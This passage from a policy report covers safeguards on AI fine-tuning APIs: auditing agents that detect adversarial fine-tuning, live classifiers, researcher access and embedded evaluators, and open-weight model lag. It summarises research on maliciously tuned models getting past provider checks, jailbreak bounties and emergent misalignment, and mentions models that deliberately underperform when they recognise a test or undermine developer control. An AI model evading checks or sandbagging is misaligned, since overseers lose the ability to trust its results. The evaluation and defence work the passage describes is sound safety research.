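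If these defences fail, the provider can try to repair the tuned model, but it first has to notice that the model needs repairing. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Antidote, a method that removes the weights it identifies as harmful, with little loss of usefulness.

### Testing the tuned model

OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, advice on crime and highly sensitive data. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Customers can't change Microsoft's limits, and they don't pay for a training run that fails the test.

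Neither company's guide gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes what was probably a false alarm. A developer trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans, and the model passed the safety evaluations. When the developer repeated the job with the same data and settings, the new model failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this and advised waiting a day or two before retrying.

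A fixed set of test questions can't reveal behaviour that appears only in response to cues the questions don't contain. Tuned models have passed standard tests and then misbehaved when a prompt included such cues, so a provider needs to choose some of its test questions after looking at the training data.

### AI agents as auditors

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to detect adversarial fine-tuning. The agent can read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and question the model before and after tuning. It can also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt the benchmark to patterns found in the data. It continues until it has enough evidence to give the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

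The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to make 13 models, eight deliberately harmful and five legitimate, and tested the agent on them in more than 1,400 audits. The eight harmful models had got past the defences in place at the time.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
| Training data, both models and the standard benchmark | 35.6% |
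| All tools | 56.2% |

With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight harmful models in at least some audits, but it missed them 44% of the time. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, its detection rate fell to 6.2%. Using only the training data and conversations with the models, a single audit detected 5.6% of harmful models without a false alarm. A second agent that reviewed ten such audits of the same model detected 49.4%, also without a false alarm.

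A basic audit cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. Ten audits would therefore add roughly 8% to the cost of an average job, not counting the second agent's work.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than they look. The researchers audited each of the five legitimate models 20 times with each set of tools, so a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 audits, and five datasets can't represent everything businesses train on. The agent gave high scores to a legitimate dataset about proteins and disease because it thought the data contained false medical information. Some other high scores were partly justified, since ordinary training had slightly weakened the models' refusals.

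Even at these rates, an audit could help a provider decide which jobs people should examine. If ten of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would flag five or six of them and about 100 legitimate ones. A small team could investigate every flagged job, whereas it could never review every request that a classifier flags. The agent would miss the other four or five malicious jobs, and those customers would still get their models.

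A newer auditor would probably do better. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, which is old by late-2026 standards, and found that it detected more than OpenAI's o3 or the open-weight Qwen 2.5. They avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the work. A provider would need to relax those safeguards for its auditor. Attackers could also improve, for example by designing data to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but thought a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

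### Checking the tuned model's traffic

Once a fine-tuned model is in use, Microsoft uses classifiers to filter its prompts and answers in real time, just as it does for an untuned model. The classifiers can block a harmful answer even if the model no longer refuses to write one.

But classifiers have to catch more harmful requests if fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Suppose safety training stops 90% of harmful requests and a classifier stops 95% of the rest, so 0.5% get through (0.10 × 0.05). If fine-tuning removes the refusals completely and the classifier works as well as before, 5% get through, ten times as many. These rates are invented, and none of the three companies provides real ones for tuned models in its fine-tuning guide.

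Classifiers are also poorly suited to catching some of the harms fine-tuning can cause. A filter for violent or sexual content isn't designed to block insecure code or bad financial advice. The provider might have to rely on account monitoring to notice such misuse.

### A hospital's clinical notes

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune an OpenAI model on 20,000 clinical notes so that it drafts discharge summaries in the hospital's usual style. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, so the hospital applies to Microsoft.

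It would probably pass the vetting, since it is an established organisation with a clear purpose. The purpose matters because Microsoft recommends human review and advises against uses that could seriously injure someone, such as diagnosing patients or prescribing drugs. Drafting summaries for a doctor to check is easier to justify.

The data screening is more likely to stop the hospital's fine-tuning job. Psychiatric notes describe suicide attempts, emergency notes describe stabbings, and notes from a sexual health clinic describe sex. A filter that accounts for medical context might allow these notes, but one that screens mainly by subject could reject the job. If the hospital removed those notes and tried again, the model would have the least training on psychiatric patients and victims of violence, and might write worse summaries for them.

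Constrained training shouldn't cause the hospital much trouble, because it has no need to weaken the model's refusals. The tuned model could fail the final test if it answered questions about self-harm in the detailed style of a clinical note. An auditing agent might also mistake unusual medical data for misinformation, as it did with the dataset about proteins and disease. A person with medical training could correct that mistake quickly if the provider offered an appeal.

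After release, the hospital could face false alarms every day, because new notes would contain the same subjects. Microsoft's filters for live traffic have configurable thresholds, so the hospital may be able to adjust them, unlike the fixed limits in the fine-tuning checks.

Microsoft says that neither OpenAI nor other customers can see the training data, and that it won't use the data to train foundation models without permission. It encrypts the files and stores them in the hospital's own cloud account, where the hospital can delete them. The safety checks run in a private workspace, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict.

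Live prompts have less protection by default. If the monitoring system flags a conversation or detects a pattern of possible abuse, authorised Microsoft employees can read the relevant prompts and answers. For models running in the European Economic Area, those employees must also be located there. An approved hospital can opt out of human review, though Microsoft warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate. If automated checks later find signs of serious abuse, Microsoft may restrict the hospital's access or ask it to allow human review again.

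A model fine-tuned on patient records can leak them. Microsoft warns that a poorly tuned model may repeat its training data word for word, and makes customers responsible for removing personal information before tuning. Otherwise, the model's answers might show a hospital employee part of a record that the employee has no right to see. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare disease and a date can together identify someone.

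A hospital that already fine-tunes with OpenAI would have different protections. OpenAI keeps uploaded training files until the customer deletes them, and doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning. For customers it approves, however, it leaves their content out of the abuse logs in most cases. OpenAI's agreement for health data covers only certain services, so the hospital would have to confirm that fine-tuning is one of them. OpenAI doesn't use fine-tuning data to improve its own models unless the customer opts in.

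With Google, the hospital could encrypt the data with its own keys. According to Google Cloud's guide in December 2025, it stored the prepared dataset and the tuned model in the region where the job ran, but could move the computation to other US or EU regions. A hospital that must process records within one country would need to rule out such a move before uploading anything.

### Gated fine-tuning or none

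In gated fine-tuning, the provider approves each customer and checks their training jobs. Supporters can point out that thousands of organisations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that some tasks depend on judgments that are hard to put into a prompt. Approval lets these customers continue while keeping out anonymous attackers. The provider also keeps the weights, so it can shut down a tuned model if it discovers a problem later.

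One argument against offering fine-tuning is that providers' checks miss some harmful jobs. An attacker needs to get only one job through, and can then use the resulting model for thousands of requests. In the auditing study, eight harmful models passed OpenAI's checks, and the best auditing setup still missed harmful fine-tuning almost half of the time. For a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, even one failure might be too many. A provider that doesn't offer fine-tuning removes this risk from its own service.

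Supporters can reply that the auditor's miss rate isn't the failure rate of the whole system, because the attacker also has to pass the vetting and the classifiers still check what the tuned model writes. This reply is stronger if the safeguards fail for different reasons than if the same attack gets past several of them. The studies mostly test one or two defences at a time, so they don't show how well all of them would work together on a current frontier model.

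Opponents also argue that prompting, retrieval or a smaller tuned model would serve most businesses well enough. The hospital might lose little by instead giving a newer model a few sample summaries in each prompt. But a ban would also deny fine-tuning to the customers who do need it.

Supporters can also point out that OpenAI already accepts some risk from customers it trusts, since it lets vetted security firms use models trained to refuse less. However, OpenAI chooses what those models will do and can test one version thoroughly before sharing it. Fine-tuning creates a different model for every customer, and a company approved for security work could also weaken its model's refusals on biology.

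A provider can set a different fine-tuning policy for each model. Gated fine-tuning is easy to justify for a small model that would be of little help to an attacker even if it never refused. For the strongest models, the published defences don't yet justify opening fine-tuning to a broad group of customers. A provider could start with a few approved organisations, restrict each tuned model to the job it was trained for, and have people review every dataset. That would be expensive, and a hospital with confidential notes might not agree to the review.

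## What access do outside researchers need?

To find out how a model fails, outside researchers often need access that ordinary customers don't have. Anyone with an API key can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but finding out what it could do without its safeguards, or why it behaves as it does, takes deeper access, which providers give to few people.

### Matching the question to the access

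| Research question | Access needed | Problem with less access |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model behave harmfully? | Prompting the version that customers use | Another version may behave differently |
| What is the worst it could do? | A version that doesn't refuse, or fine-tuning | Refusals can hide an ability |
| Why does it behave this way? | Activations or weights | The model's own explanation may be wrong |
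| Did its training cause the problem? | Training data and records | Researchers have to guess |
| Does an earlier result hold up? | The same version, unchanged | An update could explain a different result |

If a model refuses 90 of 100 difficult questions about viruses, researchers learn that its safeguards work on those 90, but not whether it could have answered them correctly. To test that, companies make "helpful-only" models, which they train to answer any request. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts used one to judge how much GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent could help a novice.

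Fine-tuning shows what an attacker could add to a model. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups could have run training on that scale, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. It adopted some of the changes they recommended. The reviewers could improve the test without running it, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it had done.

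Replication needs less access, but the provider has to keep model versions available and unchanged for longer. Otherwise, if one group finds that a model lies in 20% of tests and another group gets 12%, they can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the company changed the model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) therefore recommended clear version numbers and stable versions.

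*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed research APIs that would offer more access than commercial ones but keep the weights on the provider's servers. Each researcher would get "minimally sufficient access", the least that their work requires. Someone testing for political bias might need only stable model versions and token probabilities, while someone studying how a model represents politics would need activations. This principle limits what can leak, but somebody has to decide what is sufficient, and a researcher exploring an unexpected result may not know in advance what access they will need.

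### Is black-box testing enough?

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change inside the model would affect its output), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

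Their first argument is that a model has too many possible inputs to test. A model that fails on one question in 10,000 would pass a test of 3,000 random questions about 74% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If it then received 10 million similar requests a day, it would fail on about 1,000 of them. Auditors can do better than asking random questions, but they may never think of the unusual input that causes a failure.

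An auditor with gradients can search for such inputs systematically. This works especially well on image models, where an attacker can adjust each pixel slightly, and is harder on language models because words can't change by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand have produced some of the most effective attacks on language models. Researchers have also developed attacks on open-weight models and used them successfully on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Black-box auditors are therefore less limited in finding jailbreaks than in other work.

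Black-box auditors also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. Their scores therefore measure the product a customer gets rather than what the model itself can do, as in Artificial Analysis's tests of Claude Fable 5.

Explaining a failure is harder still. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor can say "I'm a conservative" in some chats and "I'm a liberal" in others, then compare the answers. If the answers match, the model may still flatter users on a topic the auditor didn't try. With access to activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier can't do this, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is imperfect because the model could store the information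 in a form the classifier misses.

Researchers have learned a lot from black-box studies. Betley and colleagues needed fine-tuning access to create emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but they detected it just by asking the model questions. Only OpenAI's own researchers, who had access to the model's activations, could look inside it for the cause.

In an auditing experiment by Egler and colleagues, an agent caught nearly twice as many maliciously tuned models when it could read the training data and query the models before and after tuning as when it had only a benchmark. The experiment was small, but it supports Casper and colleagues and gives a rough measure of what outside-the-box access adds.

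*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, and auditors can easily repeat them. Weights alone would mislead someone assessing a product's safety, because the provider's classifiers run separately. The paper accepts that some contexts may call for stronger access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. A black-box audit can prove that a model behaves harmfully, but finding no harmful behavior is weak evidence that the model is safe.

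### When a safety test breaks the rules

To find out whether a model will help write a scam, a researcher has to ask it to. The provider's monitoring may be unable to distinguish the researcher from a criminal, and the provider's terms may forbid the request no matter who sends it. If the provider closes the account, the researcher loses access to the model before finishing the study.

Researchers also worry about lawsuits. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and getting around technical controls in *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*. The Supreme Court narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, but NTIA notes that this didn't fully remove researchers' fears.

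In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit to protecting people who do safety research in good faith from legal retaliation (a legal safe harbour) and from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour matters more from day to day, because companies rarely sue academics but an automated system can suspend an account in seconds.

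A company that offers a safe harbour could still have its model refuse requests, block dangerous outputs and investigate suspicious accounts, so it would have defences against criminals who claim to be researchers. Deciding who acted in good faith is harder. If the company decides alone, a researcher who embarrasses it has little protection.

Longpre and many of the same researchers published a sequel in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reports, company programmes that accept reports of more kinds of flaw, and a shared system for passing reports between developers. The shared system would help when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, because reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed.

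Companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. Several already protected people who reported conventional security flaws, and in 2024 OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety. Such protection reduces researchers' fear of a lawsuit but doesn't guarantee that their accounts will stay open. Companies also sign contracts that allow chosen evaluators to run risky tests, but these don't cover other researchers.

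### Credits, bounties and government institutes

Some companies give researchers free API credits. The credits can help a university group send a model 100,000 prompts, but they don't give it access to the model's activations or to a version without refusals. Longpre and colleagues found such programmes an inadequate substitute for independent access, because they had too little money, represented too few communities and were not independent of the companies' interests. A company that chooses the recipients can favour projects unlikely to embarrass it, even without meaning to.

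Bug bounties pay people for finding particular flaws. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. Applicants needed approval and had to keep their findings confidential. Bounties attract skilled attackers, but the company decides which flaws count. Bounties don't help researchers who want to measure how often a model's answers are discriminatory or understand why some are deceptive.

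Outside companies and nonprofits can get deeper access by testing models under contract. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers early versions, with and without safeguards, and let several read the model's original reasoning, which can reveal when a model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the results. But under the terms it released in November 2025, testers needed its written approval before publishing.

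Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money and can handle classified information. The British government said in a written parliamentary answer on December 3 that its AI Security Institute (AISI) continues to test the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But the institute can miss a model if the company doesn't cooperate. Ruberry reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

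### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks. A company's employees may use a model for months before the public can, and it could do serious damage in that time. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which nobody can test by prompting the model.

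METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked more closely with AI companies during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' original reasoning. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six people and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

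The first large assessment took about eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The staff time comes to roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, which is little for judging how quickly AI is speeding up research at a leading company.

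METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data, which let METR find things that outsiders couldn't have. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

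Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

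By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Deeper access makes an evaluator's conclusions better informed but can make them harder for others to check.

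In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused in a letter on December 4, though it accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that a company can keep something from the public and still show it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026). Both letters are in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

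Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because its staff have social ties to AI company employees, its team is small and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence against the concern about social ties. The other two concerns remain. The one about access is the most serious, because an evaluator that expects to lose access may withhold some criticism.

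Money could create similar pressure. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

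### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduced four organisations with narrower assignments.

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months.
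- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

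Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce staff will be able to read models' original reasoning and use at least one unreleased OpenAI model, but they can't publish results about unreleased models. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

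According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks but also lets it withhold confirmation of an awkward fact, though Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looks more like contract work.

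| Route | Depth | Independence | Publication | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Usually the ordinary API | Company picks recipients | Usually the researcher's choice | People who need internal access |
| Bug bounties | A product or safeguard | Company sets the target and pays | Often restricted | People studying other harms |
| Contract testing at OpenAI (2025 terms) | Early models, some without safeguards | OpenAI offers payment | OpenAI must approve | Groups OpenAI doesn't choose |
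| UK AISI | Models before release | Government body; companies can decline | Depends partly on agreements with companies | Academics outside the institute |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff | No payment; Anthropic can end access | No veto, but redactions | Nearly everyone else |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models and records | Varies; Transluce takes no payment | Redactions, and other limits in some agreements | Nearly everyone else |

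At most a few dozen people get the deepest access, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries about the scientists who don't. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing it would let outsiders judge the evaluators' work and let other companies copy useful safety methods. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

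Outsiders who lack access to a model also can't use it to help with their research. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that safety groups need the same models as company employees because AI could soon do much of the groups' research. Restrictions such as Fable 5's limits on AI development work can widen the gap in access between these groups and company employees.

### Why companies refuse, and the replies

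Companies fear that outsiders will steal a model or reveal how they trained it. Casper and colleagues, like Shevlane, suggest running researchers' programs on the provider's servers. They add that a researcher could first develop the program on a mock model. Running the programs safely is hard because some combinations of the model's internal numbers would let a researcher reconstruct the weights. The company would have to check requests, and someone else would need to settle disputes over refusals.

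On-site access allows more flexible work with less risk of copying. Researchers use the company's computers in a secure room, under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. They also argue that auditors may be less of a risk than employees, since AI companies often hire each other's researchers, who bring their knowledge with them. But nuclear inspectors work under treaties, and Casper and colleagues doubt that a company could hold visitors to the same rules as its staff without outside legal backing.

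*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a taskforce of AI developers, evaluators and security experts working on these risks. Common rules would help small research groups, which can't negotiate a separate security arrangement with every company.

Misuse is a stronger reason for caution with models that don't refuse. A thief who stole a researcher's laptop could use an API key stored on it to get such a model's help with a weapon. The provider can limit the model to approved people on its own premises and log everything they do. The risk justifies denying access to most people, including many honest ones, but not to everyone, since OpenAI has already given biology experts a helpful-only model.

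Only some research raises concerns about customers' privacy. Someone studying whether training taught a model to deceive can use transcripts from training and tests, as Transluce plans to. Someone studying how people in distress use chatbots needs real conversations. Mozilla recommended developing ways for users to contribute their own data and having companies publish reports on how people use their models. Volunteers may differ from other users, so neither method would fully replace the company's records.

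The remaining issue is cost. Companies have to supply computing power, secure rooms and employees who can answer questions, so they can't host every researcher with a good idea. Mozilla proposed that an independent body choose the researchers, which would also prevent companies from picking only friendly ones. A research API with levels of access based on trust, which the research group GovAI suggested to NTIA, could serve many more people than on-site access. Companies would still have to pay part of the cost, and no common system yet requires them to.

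### Experiments that depended on OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Academics could do some of this research without a special agreement while OpenAI sold fine-tuning to the public. Betley and colleagues used the service to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Egler and colleagues used it to make malicious models that got past OpenAI's checks. The second kind of experiment is particularly hard to do elsewhere, because testing a provider's screening requires submitting a job to that provider.

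The closure already excludes university groups that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, the remaining groups won't be able to query their fine-tuned versions on OpenAI's platform. If a reviewer then asks for another control experiment, the researchers will have only the answers they saved.

Some research can continue on the models that Microsoft and Google still let customers fine-tune. But Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, while many of the published experiments used supervised fine-tuning. If one of those experiments were repeated on GPT-5 with reinforcement fine-tuning and gave a different result, the cause could be the method or the model.

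Open-weight models are better for studying causes because researchers can see the weights and activations and keep the same version indefinitely, but they are less useful for finding out whether a particular closed model has a problem. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent emergent misalignment only in open-weight models with more than 200 billion weights. A model that size takes over 400 gigabytes before training begins, which is more than many university groups can handle without a service such as Tinker.

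OpenAI could preserve much of this work without reopening fine-tuning to the public. It could keep a frozen copy of GPT-4.1 for approved researchers, fine-tune it on datasets they submit, and let them query the resulting models through an API. GPT-4.1 is far weaker than the company's current models, so the risk of misuse would be small. Running an old model for a few hundred researchers would cost money, but it would let them check published findings on the model that produced them.

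## Do API restrictions matter when open-weight models exist?

Restricting an API can keep people from misusing the newest models, but often only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is as good. Critics conclude that the restrictions aren't worth their cost. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.
2. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.
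3. A criminal who can't use a closed model can therefore wait a few months, or make do with today's open models.
4. Meanwhile, honest customers have to put up with identity checks, data retention and wrongly blocked requests.

The first step is mostly right, and an attacker may not even need to retrain the model. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop exploits without objecting. But running such a model requires a lot of memory. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, about 88 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most people would have to rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts or tunes open models, and that company can check its customers too.

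The rest of the argument depends on how long a criminal has to wait, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but outsiders can't use those, so the gap between public models matters more here.

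Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident.

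In cybersecurity, Britain's AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks and one almost seven months older on simulated attacks against whole networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

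AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares an open-weight model with one that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. The two performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. A hacker whom Anthropic would have turned away in June could therefore download a model with similar abilities in November.

The gap can be wider on a single test. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart tested K3 on writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

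None of these studies measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other subjects. In biology, the lag may also matter less than the absolute capability of open models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models already outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. An open model could be well behind them and still be useful to someone with no training.

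### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older technology. If criminals would break into 100 hospitals a year without a model and 104 with it, the model's marginal risk is four break-ins a year, even if criminals use it in all 104.

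Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. They also work for an API. Suppose a provider is considering whether to let unvetted customers write exploits, and is worried about ransomware. It would:

1. specify the threat, such as small criminal groups attacking hospitals;
2. estimate how much damage those groups already do;
3. examine existing defences, such as backups and software updates;
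4. look for evidence that its model would add to the damage;
5. consider how hard the added attacks would be to stop;
6. state its assumptions and what it doesn't know.

Many arguments about open models cover only some of these steps. For example, showing that a model can write an exploit, or that exploits are already for sale, does not establish how much risk the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 too little research to establish this marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

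A weakness of this method is that the baseline keeps rising. Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying it still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. A closed provider could now point to K3.1 Pro as a reason to relax its own safeguards. If ten releases in a row each raised attackers' success rate by two percentage points, none would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 20 points. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues warned about this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and recommended that developers also consider the absolute risk.

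Moonshot's comparison also leaves out the difference in access. A closed model with the same test score is less useful to a criminal if its provider blocks the request or closes the account.

### What an eight-month delay is worth

Suppose a provider releases a model with new hacking abilities only to vetted defenders, and open models are eight months behind. The defenders use it to find 800 flaws in hospital software and fix 100 a month. How much the restriction helps depends on how good a model the attackers need.

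| What the attack requires | When an open model can do it | Delay from the restriction | Flaws still open by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the new model can do | September 1 | 8 months | 0 |
| A somewhat weaker model | March 1 | 2 months | 600 |
| A model that is already open | Already | None | 800 |

The restriction can therefore delay attackers by at most eight months, and many attacks fall into the lower rows. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Restricting Claude or GPT-6 does not delay an attacker who needs only exploits like these. Other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce a demonstration that had caused alarm about Claude Fable 5.

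For attacks that do need the newest model, AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used it by giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The delay helps little if hospitals don't install the fixes. In October 2026, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert thought that more people and money were going into patching (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Lambert also cited a report that emergency security teams were under strain, and expected the number of vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Defenders seem to be using the lag to prepare, but it may be too short.

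The delay also repeats with each new model a provider restricts, which keeps attackers about eight months behind for as long as the lag lasts. If Chinese developers do rely on distilling Claude and GPT models, limits on distillation could make the lag longer.

Critics are right that the restrictions behind this delay burden honest customers, but good open models reduce that burden too. If an open model is good enough for a criminal, it is often good enough for a security tester whom OpenAI has rejected. The restrictions most hurt people who need the very best model and can't pass the checks.

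API controls can also catch attackers who could have used an open model but didn't. The group behind the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude, and Anthropic detected the operation and warned the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no provider would have been monitoring its activity.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

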